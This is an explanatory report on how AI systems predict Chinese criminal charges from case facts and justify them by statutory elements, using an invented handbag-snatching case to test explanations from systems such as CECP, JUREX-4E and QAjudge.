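# Explaining Criminal Charge Predictions by Statutory Elements: How AI Systems Do It and How Far the Explanations Can Be Trusted

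## What a charge prediction is and what would justify it

Charge prediction is the task of naming the criminal offence that fits a written description of the facts of a case. For example, a computer program given a paragraph about a man who took a phone from a shop counter might return "theft". Researchers in artificial intelligence and law treat the task as one part of legal judgment prediction, which also covers the applicable articles of the criminal code and the length of the sentence. Some programs also give reasons, listing the conditions that the law sets for the offence and the facts meant to satisfy each one. These reasons resemble the reasoning in a judgment, and a prosecutor or defence lawyer may be tempted to use them as such. Whether that is wise depends partly on what criminal law requires to justify a charge and partly on how the program arrived at its answer.

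### The task and its data

*Do Charge Prediction Models Learn Legal Theory?* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2022) represents the facts of a case as a sequence of words x = {x₁, x₂, …, xₙ} and defines the task as choosing one charge y from a fixed set Y of possible charges. Most programs have treated this as text classification. A developer gives the program many past cases, each labelled with its offence, and the program adjusts itself until its answers match the labels, much as a spam filter learns from sorted mail. The program may learn a legal rule or only phrases that tend to appear with an offence, and it can score highly either way. Because it must choose from Y, it cannot clear anyone unless Y includes an entry for "no crime", which the standard data lack.

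Those standard data are CAIL2018, the dataset of the Chinese AI and Law challenge. Xiao, Zhong and colleagues (2018) built it from 5,730,302 criminal documents on China Judgments Online, the website where the Supreme People's Court publishes decisions. They kept only judgments with a single defendant and dropped charges and articles that occurred fewer than 30 times, which left 2,676,075 cases covering 183 articles of the criminal code and 202 charges.

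Chinese judgments suited the purpose because courts write them to a standard layout. A pattern-matching script can extract the facts from one part and the charge, article and prison term from another, so nobody has to label millions of cases by hand. Earlier researchers had used closed or much smaller collections. CAIL2018 was public and several times larger, and it came with a competition that drew more than 200 participants. Later researchers reused its cases, often adding their own annotations, and this is the main reason so much work on charge prediction concerns Chinese criminal law.

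In early work by Xiao and colleagues, a fairly simple neural network named the right charge in 97.6% of test cases. But the ten most common charges make up 79.0% of the dataset and the ten rarest 0.12%, so a program can have high overall accuracy while failing on most of the criminal code. Xiao and colleagues also calculated the share of each charge's cases that the network identified correctly. Averaged over charges, that share was only 21.4%. An older, cruder method had lower overall accuracy (94.0%) but a much higher average across charges (56.2%).

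The word "prediction" also overstates what can be done with this data. COHUBICOL's *Chinese AI and Law dataset (CAIL2018)*, a critical review by a research project on law and computation, objects that nothing here is a forecast, because the facts come from judgments that already contain the answer. According to *Overview of CAIL2018* (2018), the competition's organisers collected 35,922 new documents for the final stage after all the teams had confirmed their models. This guarded against programs that had already seen the test cases, but it does not answer the objection, since the new facts also came from judgments. A court that has decided to convict of robbery has every reason to mention the weapon prominently, while a police report from the night of the arrest might mention it only in an inventory. A program that finds the decisive fact in a judgment has therefore been helped by the judge's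 choice of what to emphasise. COHUBICOL's reviewers add that the cases carry no dates, so a program cannot take account of changes in the law or its interpretation.

### Elements, and two ways of arranging them

A statutory element is a condition that the law requires for an offence. Intent to keep the thing taken is an element of theft, so a court must establish that intent before convicting someone of theft, however clear the other evidence is. Elements come partly from the wording of the code and partly from courts' and scholars' interpretations of it. Legal theorists then group them under general headings.

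Chinese courts mostly use the four-element theory, and An and colleagues define its elements. The subject is the person or organisation that commits the offence and can bear criminal responsibility for it. The object is whatever the criminal law protects and the offence harms, such as a person, a thing, an interest or a social relation. Conduct is the harmful behaviour. The mental state is either intent or negligence. All four must be present, so even abundant evidence of conduct cannot make up for a missing mental state.

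For theft, An and colleagues fill in the headings like this:

- Subject: any person who has reached the age of criminal responsibility, which for this offence is 16.
- Object: public or private property.
- Conduct: stealing a large amount of property, or stealing repeatedly.
- Mental state: intent, with the purpose of unlawfully possessing the property.

They illustrate the last item with a bus passenger who picks up a wallet that a neighbour has dropped, gets off to return it, cannot find the owner, and then faces arrest on suspicion of theft. The passenger has the wallet and its owner has gone to the police, but there is no theft because the passenger never meant to keep it.

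This list is incomplete. Article 264, in the English text of China Daily's *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020), covers burglary, pickpocketing and stealing with a weapon as well as large or repeated thefts. A program that relied only on An and colleagues' summary would miss a first-time burglar who took very little. The summary is adequate for a research paper, but an explanation based on it would have the same omission.

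Courts in Germany, Japan and South Korea use a three-stage theory that asks questions in a fixed order. *Beyond Guilt* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the stages with examples from Chinese law. The judge first considers the offence elements, asking whether the conduct objectively fits the definition of the crime. If someone fells three cubic metres of timber without a licence and the crime requires at least ten, the conduct does not meet the definition and the analysis ends. The second stage is unlawfulness, where the judge asks whether the conduct was justified. A man who stabs his attacker with the attacker's knife meets the definition of intentional injury, but he is justified because he acted in self-defence. The third stage is culpability, where the judge asks whether the person can be held responsible. A fifteen-year-old who steals a designer handbag has no justification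 but is too young to be convicted of theft.

The two theories usually lead to the same verdict but explain it differently. Under the four-element theory, the fifteen-year-old's age means that the subject element is missing, so there was no crime from the outset. Under the three-stage theory, the taking is still unlawful, but the fifteen-year-old is not held to blame for it. Self-defence has its own stage in the three-stage theory but no obvious place among the four elements. A program that checks those four elements could therefore find all of them met for the man with the knife, even if he acted in self-defence.

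The sources disagree about which theory Chinese judges use. Zhang and colleagues say they apply the three stages. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *JUREX-4E*, say the four-element theory dominates Chinese practice, although the debate between it and the staged theory continues. An and colleagues also report that nearly all Chinese criminal judges justify their decisions by the four elements. The weight of the evidence favours the four-element account. Liu and colleagues also think the choice matters less than it seems for developers, because they can rearrange the four elements into stages by taking the objective questions before the subjective ones.

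Common-law systems, such as those of England and the United States, divide an offence more simply into a prohibited act (*actus reus*) and a guilty mental state (*mens rea*), and treat most defences separately.

### The handbag case

This report uses one invented case throughout. A man of thirty comes up behind a woman on a street in China, pulls the handbag from her shoulder and runs. The strap slips off at once and she is unhurt. The bag and its contents are worth enough to legally count as a "relatively large amount". Police stop him two streets away and find a wooden baton in his belt. He never drew it and the woman never saw it, but he tells the officers that he brought it in case anyone tried to stop him.

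Two offences could apply. Article 267 of the Chinese Criminal Law covers forcible seizure, which is punishable by anything from a fine alone to three years in prison when the amount is relatively large. Article 263 covers robbery, the taking of property "by violence, coercion or any other method", which carries at least three years in prison and ordinarily at most ten. Lawyers and computer scientists call two charges confusable when, as here, the offences share most of their elements and differ in one.

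A legal clue is a word or passage in the facts that someone cites as showing that an element is or is not met. Sorting the clues in the handbag case by element shows where the difficulty lies:

| Element | Legal clue | Does it separate the two charges? |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | "a man of thirty" | No |
| Object | the handbag and its contents | No |
| Mental state | he pulls the bag away and runs | No: he means to keep it either way |
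| Conduct | he pulls the bag from her shoulder, with a baton in his belt | Yes |

The age matters because the law holds people responsible for robbery from 14, according to the abstract of *抢劫罪主体的法理分析与司法认定*, a Chinese article on who can commit robbery. Only conduct separates the charges for an adult, but the subject element would also separate them for a fifteen-year-old.

Pulling the bag away is, by itself, forcible seizure. But the man was carrying a baton, and the second paragraph of Article 267 requires courts to convict and punish anyone who commits forcible seizure "with weapons" for robbery under Article 263. He need not use the weapon or threaten anyone with it. An and colleagues' rationale is that being armed could coerce the victim. If he had swung the baton at a passer-by who tried to hold him, Article 269 would also have made the offence robbery, because it covers thieves and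 snatchers who use violence at the scene to resist arrest. If he had instead slipped the bag quietly from the back of a chair while carrying the baton, the offence would have remained theft, although carrying a weapon brings even a small theft within Article 264.

Article 267 does not define a weapon, which leaves open whether a baton is one. Translations also differ, and the older English text in China Daily's *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015) has "lethal weapons", which might suggest only guns and knives. The Supreme People's Court settled the point in its 2000 interpretation on robbery cases. The rule on armed seizure covers implements that the state forbids individuals to carry, such as guns, explosives and controlled knives, and any other implement that the offender carries in order to commit a crime. A police baton may well be in the first group. A list from China's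 Ministry of Transport of things that ship passengers may not bring aboard, *国内水路运输旅客禁止携带和禁止托运物品目录*, puts police batons among controlled implements, though a luggage rule is only weak evidence about robbery. A plain wooden baton counts if the man carried it for the crime. His remark to the officers shows that he did, so robbery is the right charge.

A good explanation would have to cite that remark as well as the baton. If the man were a nightwatchman on his way home from work, the same baton in his belt might leave the charge at forcible seizure. In one of their experiments, An and colleagues add the words "armed with a baton" to accounts of forcible seizure and count robbery as the correct answer, without asking why the man had the baton.

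### Four questions to put to an explanation

Suppose a program reads the handbag case and answers "robbery", with a paragraph of reasons. Researchers normally count the charge as right if it matches the charge in the judgment, and the accuracy figures for CAIL2018 measure only this match.

A reader can also ask whether the reasoning is legally correct, meaning whether the stated elements, facts and inferences hold in law. Suppose the program explains that the man committed robbery because he used violence against the woman when he pulled the bag from her shoulder. Robbery is the correct charge, but pulling a bag from someone's shoulder is ordinary forcible seizure, and if it counted as violence under Article 263, Article 267 would cover very little. The explanation also leaves out the baton. By the same reasoning, a snatcher who carried nothing would face a minimum of three years in prison,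 when the law would have allowed a fine.

Errors of this kind occur in practice. An and colleagues tested which element Lawformer, a language model trained on Chinese legal cases, associates with each sentence of the facts. In misappropriation of funds, an employee's failure to return the company's money can form part of the conduct, and the model linked the phrase "did not pay back the money" with the conduct element regardless of context. In one case, the employee had taken 140,000 yuan for personal expenses, and the sentence about not repaying described what happened after the investigation had begun. The offence was already complete by then, so the failure to repay proved no element of it. A program could predict misappropriation correctly in such a case and still cite a legally irrelevant fact.

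*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) defines faithfulness, a separate property, as the extent to which an explanation accurately reflects the model's underlying decision process. Even if the program's reasons were flawless, citing the baton, the remark to the police and the second paragraph of Article 267, it may have answered "robbery" because descriptions of street crimes against women in its training data mostly ended with that charge. No lawyer could detect this by reading the explanation. Someone would have to experiment on the program, for example by deleting the baton from the facts and seeing whether the charge changes. A faulty explanation can also be faithful. If the program did respond to the pulling as though it were violence, the faulty explanation about violence accurately reflects its decision process, and a developer could use it to find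 where the program goes wrong.

Herrewijnen and colleagues call an explanation plausible if it convinces the reader, which depends on the reader as much as on the text. In their example, a medical explanation full of technical terms persuades a layperson, while a doctor spots the flawed reasoning. A paragraph with the right article numbers could easily persuade a defendant or a busy clerk in the same way. Herrewijnen and colleagues also cite studies in which people found a model's explanations persuasive even when its answer was wrong. A convincing explanation can therefore make an error harder to catch than a bare answer would.

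How much the faithfulness of an explanation matters depends on what the reader wants to do with it. Lawyers judge an argument by whether it holds, and an appeal court reviews the reasons in a judgment without asking what passed through the judge's mind. Herrewijnen and colleagues partly take this view when they suggest that people should evaluate a model's explanations critically as arguments, rather than treat them as reports of how it reached its answer. Yet they also insist that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. The two positions are easier to reconcile if they apply to different uses. A prosecutor who has checked the baton and the man's remark against Article 267 has a sound reason to charge robbery in this case, however the program reached its answer, but she can't yet expect that it would have answered "forcible seizure" if there had been no baton in the man's belt.

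## Writing down the elements of each offence

To check the handbag case against robbery, a program needs to know what robbery requires. The criminal code supplies only part of this. Article 263 mentions violence without defining it, and the rule that decides the handbag case is in Article 267, under a different offence. Language models have learned a good deal of criminal law from their training text, and some developers rely on that. In one prompt from *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026), the model receives the facts, with details sorted by subject, object, act and mental state, and has to determine whether the conduct meets "the Constituent Elements of the crime". If developers write the definition down, a lawyer can inspect and correct it before the program handles any cases, which isn't possible when the model supplies the definition from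 memory.

To get written definitions, developers have designed a few attributes by hand, asked a language model, or had lawyers write them. One team's attributes took less than ten hours of annotation, while another team's legal definitions took seven months.

### Ten attributes for 149 charges

*Exploiting Machine Learning Models for Chinese Legal Documents Labeling* (Lin, Kuo and colleagues, 2012), an early attempt from Taiwan, defines 21 labels for just two offences, robbery and extortion by intimidation. *Few-Shot Charge Prediction with Discriminative Legal Attributes* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2018) covers 149 Chinese charges with only ten yes-or-no attributes.

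They first trained an ordinary neural network and noted which charges it confused. Three master's students in criminal law studied the confused pairs and chose attributes to separate them: profit purpose, buying and selling, death, violence, involvement of a state organ, a public place, the purpose of illegal possession, physical injury, intent, and whether the crime happened during production. The students then marked each charge "yes", "no" or "not available" on every attribute. Manslaughter, for example, is "yes" on death, "no" on intent and "not available" on state organs, because it may or may not involve one.

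The new network learned to predict the attributes and the charge together. This helped most with rare offences, because a program can learn to recognise violence from cases with common charges and apply that to cases with rare ones. On the smallest dataset, the average F1 score (which penalises both missed cases and false alarms) for the 49 charges with ten cases or fewer rose from 32.6 to 49.7, while overall accuracy stayed at about 93%.

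The attributes are very incomplete as definitions of offences, though. None of them records the offender's age or whether he carried a weapon. Hu and colleagues call the attributes "simple" and acknowledge that charges have more complex conditions.

The labelling causes a less obvious problem, because each case inherited the attributes of its charge without anyone reading the case itself. Hu and colleagues treat violence as the only factor separating robbery from theft, so robbery is presumably marked "yes" on violence. The handbag case, recorded as a robbery, would then enter the training data as a violent crime, although the man used no violence in the legal sense. Training on such cases pushes a program towards treating the pull on the strap as violence, the same mistake as in the faulty explanation given earlier.

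Cheng, Bi and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge-aware Method for Confusing Charge Prediction*, objected that this approach needed too much expert work. They instead took ready-made four-element descriptions of 435 charges from a Chinese legal website. This solved the coverage problem, but the accuracy of the descriptions depends on who wrote them, and computer scientists are not well placed to check it. Cheng and colleagues write that robbery differs from theft in whether the defendant intended to harm the victim. But a robber who threatens a shopkeeper commits robbery even if he hopes that nobody gets hurt.

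### Asking a language model

A developer can now have a model write definitions for every charge in an afternoon. Liu and colleagues tried this by giving GPT-4o the relevant articles of the code and asking for the four elements. Legal experts then examined the results for several charges.

GPT-4o's description of misappropriation of public funds had two faults. It gave the object of the offence as the management of public funds and the integrity of officials, but left out the right to benefit from the use of the money, which the experts considered necessary to identify the charge. For the conduct, it copied the phrase "misappropriating public funds for personal use" from the code, but a 2002 legislative interpretation gives "personal use" a technical meaning with three branches. These include lending the money to another organisation in one's own name, and lending it in the name of one's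 own organisation in return for a personal benefit. A program with only the copied phrase might clear an official who lent the money to a company and never spent any of it on himself.

A model can also extract elements from a decided case. *GLIER* (2026), a system for finding similar cases, has a model read a judgment together with the charge and extract four to six elements "that support the conviction". This is reasonable for a search engine, but it would be a poor source for explaining a charge, because a model asked for elements that support the conviction may omit a condition that the facts leave in doubt.

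### Seven months of lawyers' work

Liu and colleagues built JUREX-4E, a knowledge base that defines 155 charges. It includes the charges that appear more than 3,000 times in CAIL2018, which together account for 91.71% of its cases. Five annotators, who had all passed China's national judicial examination, divided each charge into the four elements and refined each element in four rounds. They started with the article that creates the offence, then used related articles and judicial interpretations, then guiding cases (decisions that the Supreme People's Court designates as examples), and finally academic writing. This order reflects legal force, since articles and interpretations bind Chinese courts, while cases and scholarship serve only as references.

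The word "violence" in the definition of robbery shows why one round would not have been enough. Article 263 implies that the offender acts intentionally, but it does not specify whether the violence must be against a person.

In the next round the annotators found an answer in Article 289, under which the ringleaders of a mob that destroys or seizes property may be punished for robbery. This suggests that violence can include acts against property. But under a 2016 guiding opinion of the Supreme People's Court, if a thief or snatcher uses only minor force to get away and causes no injury above a set threshold, that force does not count as violence and the offence does not become robbery.

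There are few guiding cases, so for rarer charges the annotators also used model cases from other official collections. For robbery, they cite a case in which a man tied up a victim to molest her and then took her phone. They conclude that the continuing molestation was violence for the purposes of robbery because it kept her under restraint, even though it caused no physical injury.

Academic writers disagree about how much force counts as violence. The mainstream view in China requires violence that endangers life or health, while others accept any force sufficient to subdue the victim. JUREX-4E records both positions. Taken literally, the mainstream view is hard to reconcile with the molestation case. Article 289 and that case widen the meaning of violence, the 2016 opinion narrows it, and a short definition would omit both these differences and the academic disagreement.

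The lawyers' definitions average 473 words, about four times as long as GPT-4o's, which average 115. Most of the difference is in the conduct element, which averages 343 words in the lawyers' definitions and 48 in GPT-4o's.

### Better definitions, slightly better answers

Liu and colleagues had three postgraduates in criminal law and a master's student in legal science and technology rate both sets of definitions for six complicated charges from 1 to 5. The raters did not know who had written each definition, or that a model had written any of them. The lawyers' definitions averaged 4.60 and GPT-4o's 3.96. The gaps were largest for completeness (4.65 against 3.79) and for representativeness, meaning coverage of the situations that courts typically see (4.48 against 3.60). They were smaller for precision (4.69 against 4.12) and for standardised wording (4.56 against 4.33). The test was small,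 and a definition four times as long will tend to look more complete. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may well do better. Still, the ratings are consistent with GPT-4o's errors on misappropriation, where its text read well but lacked something a court would need.

The next test was whether better definitions lead to better answers. GPT-4o received the facts of 13,962 cases and, for each one, had to choose between two easily confused charges: fraud or extortion, embezzlement or misappropriation of public funds, abuse of power or dereliction of duty.

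| What GPT-4o received with the facts | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The names of the two charges | 88.72% |
| The names and the relevant articles | 92.09% |
| Definitions written by GPT-4o | 92.40% |
| Definitions written by GPT-4o from keywords that experts had checked | 92.84% |
| Definitions written by lawyers | 93.05% |

Replacing the model's definitions with the lawyers' raised accuracy by 0.65 percentage points, or roughly 85 more correct answers in the whole set. (The paper's introduction gives 0.70%, which is the same gain relative to the earlier 92.40%.) The improvement is tiny, though statistically significant for all three pairs. With two other models, Qwen2.5-72B and the legal model Farui-plus, the gain was 0.14 and 0.12 points. For embezzlement and misappropriation, the pair in which GPT-4o's definition had omitted a core part of the object, the text of the code alone did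 marginally better than the lawyers' definitions, 92.64% against 92.57%.

Adding so much law made little difference partly because the task requires little of it. The program is told that one of two charges is correct, so it needs only the element that separates them, and the articles usually state that element. Naming a charge from scratch is far harder. GPT-4o scored 59.78% in a pilot with 300 cases and no list of charges. The facts also come from judgments, so they reflect the judge's emphasis. Some of the remaining errors may come from ambiguous facts or from the model misreading them, rather than from the definitions.

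The test also could not show whether the definitions improve explanations, because the prompt told GPT-4o to output only the charge. Even if a fuller definition would have helped it cite the right facts for a charge it would have chosen anyway, its accuracy would have been the same. The small gain is still good evidence that lawyers' definitions add little when a program only has to choose between two charges.

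### How a definition misleads

None of the three pairs involves robbery, but the handbag case can serve as an example. Suppose a program applies its definition of robbery literally. The table compares the handbag case, where robbery is the correct charge, with its nightwatchman variant, where the correct charge is probably forcible seizure.

| Definition of robbery | Handbag case | Nightwatchman |
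|---|---|---|
| Violence or coercion, from Article 263 | Forcible seizure | Forcible seizure |
| The same, plus seizure "with weapons" from Article 267, taking any baton as a weapon | Robbery | Robbery |
| The same, plus the Supreme People's Court's 2000 interpretation of "weapons" | Robbery | Forcible seizure |

The shortest definition gets the handbag case wrong because it omits the rule about weapons, which is easy to miss. *抢劫罪主体的法理分析与司法认定* points out that the rules on robbery are scattered over Articles 263, 267, 269 and 289, so a person or model that looks only at robbery's own article will not find the rule. Even the short summary of robbery that Liu and colleagues use to introduce the four elements mentions only violence, coercion and other methods. Their second round of annotation includes a search through related articles, which should catch this kind of omission.

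The 2000 interpretation is also hard to fit into the four elements. Carrying a baton is conduct, but whether a plain baton counts as a weapon depends on the man's purpose in carrying it, which is a mental state. A definition that lists "carries a weapon" under conduct and "intends to keep the property" under mental state leaves out that purpose. *Charge prediction modeling with interpretation enhancement driven by double-layer criminal system* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) uses two layers instead of four elements. Its program finds candidate charges from the objective elements and then chooses among them by the subjective ones. That order would suit the handbag case, provided that someone had written the purpose of carrying the baton into the second layer.

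A definition that is correct when written can also become wrong later. Someone who defined armed seizure before the 2000 interpretation would have had no official test for weapons to include. JUREX-4E cites a 2017 edition of the criminal code, and Liu and colleagues note that a few charges in CAIL2018 have merged or changed their names. One way to avoid outdated definitions is to look up the law afresh for each case. *LawThinker* (2026) describes a program that searches 55,347 legal provisions, including judicial interpretations, and a list of 346 criminal charges as it reasons. Updating such a collection takes much less work than repeating seven months of annotation. But the program selects its searches based on the gaps it detects in its own knowledge, so if it overlooks the baton, it may never search for the rule on weapons.

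Sometimes there is no settled rule to write down. *The Definition of Means of Robbery* (Guo, 2021) describes the standard view that robbery requires enough force to suppress the victim's resistance, and that both the force and the taking must happen on the spot. Chinese courts do not apply this consistently and treat some robberies as forcible seizure, partly because the penalties for robbery are so heavy. Guo would limit robbery to acts that seriously harm or endanger the victim's health, life or liberty, or credible threats of such acts. The dispute does not affect the handbag case, since the strap slipped off at once. If the woman had held on and the man had dragged her a few steps until she let go, unhurt, one definition could make it robbery and another forcible seizure, with or without a baton. A program that contained only one definition would give its answer without showing that the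 law is unsettled.

Definitions from one legal system also often don't fit another. Macau has its own criminal law, and the Macau Court of Second Instance (2020) held that nobody can tell by eye or from ordinary experience whether an extendable baton is a weapon under the territory's weapons law, so a finding without expert evidence was an obvious error. Asking why the man carried the baton, as mainland law does, would not settle that issue. However, Macau courts (2013) counted a robber's hidden knife against him although he never used it, reasoning that it gave him confidence and weakened the victim's defence. If an AI system applied that reasoning to the handbag case, its explanation could sound persuasive while citing the wrong law.

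Developers outside China can start from their own statutes instead of the Chinese scheme. For a South Korean police system, *An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System* (Kim, Gim and colleagues, 2026) extracted 129 common elements of conduct and result from 160 legal provisions. Even with this list, GPT-4o identified the elements of a described crime with an accuracy of only 0.67, and Gemini 2.0 with 0.81.

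Liu and colleagues suggest that their annotation method could work in other legal traditions. It might, but the order of sources would have to change. Guiding cases come third in JUREX-4E because they do not bind Chinese courts, whereas in England a precedent can determine what an element means.

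## Selecting facts and matching them to elements

A program that has a definition of robbery still has to pick out the baton and the man's remark from the rest of the account and match each to the right element. From about 2018 to 2024, researchers mostly did this with fairly small neural networks trained on past judgments. Large language models have since taken over part of the work, so most of the earlier programs are now obsolete, but newer systems reuse several parts of them.

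The main difficulty was a shortage of labels. Judgments state the charge but do not mark which sentence proves which element, and paying lawyers to add these labels is slow and expensive. Researchers therefore looked for ways to identify the important facts using only the charge as a label.

### Passages learned from charge labels

An extracted rationale is an explanation made of passages copied from the case facts. Chao, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable Charge Prediction for Criminal Cases with Dynamic Rationale Attention*, trained a program to produce such rationales without showing it examples of good ones. They first cut the facts into phrases of at most six words, because single words are too little to show what happened and a whole sentence can obscure the key point.

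Two neural networks then worked as a pair. An "extractor" went through the phrases and decided which to keep. A "rewarder" saw only those phrases and guessed the charge. Training tried to minimise this cost:

cost = ‖ỹ − y‖² + λ · | ‖z‖ − η |

Here y is the correct charge and ỹ is the rewarder's prediction, so the first term grows as the prediction gets worse. The list z has a 1 for each phrase kept and a 0 for each phrase dropped, so ‖z‖ is the number kept. The developers choose η, the number they want kept, and λ, the weight given to any departure from it. The extractor must either keep or drop each phrase, so training samples many selections and makes those with lower loss more likely.

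The passages are short because of the value the developers chose for η. They are decisive because the rewarder receives no other input, and a phrase about where the man was standing takes up space that a phrase about the weapon could have filled. "Decisive" here means only that a phrase helps to tell the dataset's 50 charges apart, since the training objective has no term for whether the phrase proves an element.

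The same phrase often supports one charge and rules out another. In one case, a salesman took phones from his company's warehouse and sold them. The program picked out the words "using his position as a company salesman", which make the case embezzlement rather than theft. From an account of a fire on farmland, it kept "inadvertently ignited", which rules out arson. Chao and colleagues also compared the program's choices with the sentences that annotators had marked as important in 934 judgments. The F1 score was between 68% and 72%, but a sentence counted as found even if the program had kept only one phrase from it.

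However, a network that read only the passages predicted charges less well, with an average F1 of 75.0 across charges, against 78.1 for the same kind of network reading all the facts. Chao and colleagues therefore added a second stage, in which the final program reads all the facts and uses the extracted passages to decide which words to weight most. This raised the average to 81.0 but weakened the explanation. Unlike the rewarder, which could use only the extracted passages, the final program can use any word in the facts, so the passages no longer account for everything behind the predicted charge.

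### Clues that a reader can and cannot inspect

Two programs from 2024 offer "legal clue tracing" and "legal clue reasoning", but only a small part of this tracing and reasoning is in words that a lawyer could follow.

*SEMDR* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) first extracts the motivation, the action and the harm from the facts and discards the rest. A reader can inspect the shortened text and object if the baton is missing. The program then works on vectors, which are long lists of numbers that represent texts. Contrastive training moves the vectors of different cases further apart. The program also links cases and charges in a graph and adjusts each charge's vector using the cases connected with it. Finally, it chooses the charge whose vector is most similar to the case's. None of these later steps produces a statement that a reader could check, such as "the victim acted under threat".

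In their example, two men in a station waiting room forced a traveller to buy insurance and took his cash, phone, necklace and bank card. Without its clue-based treatment of the facts, the program gave theft a probability of 37.8%, robbery 30.1% and fraud 28.6%. The full program gave robbery 87.6%. Liu and colleagues also show that words such as "forced" and "coerced" had high attention weights for robbery. Attention weights are numbers that set how much each word or sentence contributes at one stage of a network's calculation, and developers often display them as highlighting.

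Added alone to a basic model, SEMDR's readable extraction step raised accuracy on charges from 63.7% to 69.1%. Contrastive training alone raised it to 80.6% and the graph alone to 87.7%, while the complete program reached 94.7%. Most of the improvement therefore came from contrastive training and the graph, which give a reader nothing to check.

*LegalDuet* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses "reasoning" only as a way of training vectors. For each case, a search engine finds one similar case with the same charge and fifteen similar-looking cases with different outcomes. Training moves the case's vector closer to that of the matching case and away from the others. It also moves the vector towards the correct combination of article and charge and away from fifteen wrong ones. On the smaller version of CAIL2018, this raised average F1 for charges to 86.1, from 81.1 for an ordinary language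 model of the same type. But the paper's "reasoning chain" is a template of the form "according to [article], the charge is [charge]", which the program converts into another vector.

LegalDuet outputs a charge and, at most, some highlighted words. In one case, police watched a pickpocket take a phone from a passenger at a bus stop and arrested him as he turned to leave. Another model predicted robbery, while LegalDuet correctly predicted theft and gave more weight to the phone, its value and the word "leave". Its developers interpret "leave" as a sign that there was no violent conflict. But robbers also leave, so the word may help prediction because it is more common in accounts of theft, without proving anything about violence.

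Researchers disagree about how much such highlighting explains, as Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues (2025) recount in *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting*. Jain and Wallace argued in 2019 that very different attention weights can lead to the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that an explanation can be useful without being the only possible one. Pawar and colleagues agree with Wiegreffe and Pinter, but when they deleted the sentences with the most attention, their program still made 57% of its original predictions on Indian cases.

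### Matching sentences to elements

None of these programs identifies which element a passage is supposed to prove. An earlier program, CECP, does so by selecting sentences separately for each of the four elements. Zhao, Guan and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Charge Prediction by Constitutive Elements Matching of Crimes*. They used all four elements because the objective and subjective elements do not always determine the charge. For example, stealing cables from a warehouse is theft, but if the cables are in use for communication, the offence is damaging communication equipment.

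CECP takes the elements in a fixed order: conduct, subject, mental state, object. Zhao and colleagues justify this with an investigation into arson. Officials first discover a fire, then ask whether a person caused it, then whether that person acted intentionally or carelessly, and finally whether the fire endangered public safety. The program works as follows:

1. It converts each sentence of the facts into four vectors, one for each type of element, and does the same with the written elements of every charge.
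2. Starting with conduct, it compares the sentences already chosen for that element with the conduct element of every charge. The comparison has the form fᵀWe, where f stands for the chosen sentences, e for the written element and W for a table of numbers learned in training.
3. It blends the conduct elements of all the charges into a summary in which the most relevant ones count most. It blends them because many charges have nearly identical elements, and committing to one too early could lose information.
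4. It scores every sentence not yet chosen for conduct against this summary and against a running record of what it has chosen for all the elements, and takes the best one.
5. It moves on to the next element and keeps going round until it has chosen a preset number of sentences.

A final step combines the chosen sentences with the summaries of the elements and gives each charge a probability. No lawyer labels any sentence. If the predicted charge is correct, the program's reward is the probability it gave to that charge, and if the charge is wrong, the reward is negative. The program also loses some reward for choosing a sentence it has already used for another element, which encourages it to use more of the facts.

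Zhao and colleagues tested CECP on the three datasets that Hu and colleagues used for their ten attributes, and on part of CAIL2018. The table gives the average F1 across charges.

| Dataset | Training cases | Ten-attribute network | CECP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal, small | 61,589 | 64.9 | 69.4 |
| Criminal, medium | 153,521 | 70.4 | 74.5 |
| Criminal, large | 306,900 | 75.1 | 77.9 |
| CAIL2018 | 101,275 | 83.4 | 85.2 |

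CECP also had a higher average F1 than every other program in the comparison. Its results worsened when Zhao and colleagues changed the order of the elements. All these scores measure charge prediction. To evaluate the sentences CECP selects, Zhao and colleagues offer only one case, on abuse of power, in which they judge that the program found a suitable sentence for each element. The CECP code page does include a folder of the element definitions, so a lawyer can check what law the program used.

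The design also departs from the law in two ways. The final step adds up the evidence for all four elements, so a strong match on conduct can compensate for a weak one on mental state, which the four-element theory does not allow. CECP also gives little weight to anything that hardly varies between charges. Nearly every offence requires the offender to be old enough, and everyone in the training data was convicted, so identifying the offender's age does little to help the program predict the charge.

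### The handbag case in CECP's order

This table shows the handbag case worked through by hand in the same order. It omits the second visits to subject and object, which would add nothing.

| Step | Element | Cited fact | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conduct | He pulls the bag from her shoulder and runs | Forcible seizure, with robbery still possible |
| 2 | Subject | He is thirty | Met for both charges |
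| 3 | Mental state | He pulls the bag from her shoulder and runs | He means to keep the bag: met for both |
| 4 | Object | The handbag and its contents | Property: met for both |
| 5 | Conduct | He has a wooden baton in his belt | Robbery, if the baton counts as a weapon |
| 6 | Mental state | He brought it in case anyone tried to stop him | The baton counts, so the charge is robbery |

After the first round, the answer is forcible seizure. The second round changes that answer, which requires two facts under two different elements. Repeated rounds therefore suit a rule like the one on armed seizure. But if the developers had set the number of sentences at four, the program would have stopped before it reached the baton.

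Step 3 cites the same sentence as step 1, because pulling the bag away and running shows both what the man did and what he intended. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that one sentence can be relevant to several elements, yet their penalty makes the program less likely to choose the same sentence twice. The program may then cite a weaker sentence for the mental state.

CECP outputs only sentences, weights and a charge, so a lawyer would have to fill in the last column by deciding whether particular facts fall under each legal element. Lawyers call this step subsumption. It is the hardest part of the handbag case because of the baton.

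### Questions, causal graphs and word lists

QAjudge, a program described in *Iteratively Questioning and Answering for Interpretable Legal Judgment Prediction* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2020), gives something like a decision at each step. One of its three networks selects a question from a fixed list, another answers it from the facts, and the third predicts the judgment from the answers. If the predicted charge is wrong, a lawyer can look for the wrong answer but can't see why the network gave it. Zhong and colleagues report that QAjudge performed about as well as the best programs of the time.

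Zhong and colleagues also say that QAjudge follows the presumption of innocence and the principle of trying a case element by element. But they rewarded it for asking as few questions as possible, which conflicts with the second principle, because a court cannot skip an element just because the answer is usually the same. In the handbag case, QAjudge might establish that the man took the bag openly and did not hurt the woman, then settle on forcible seizure without asking about weapons.

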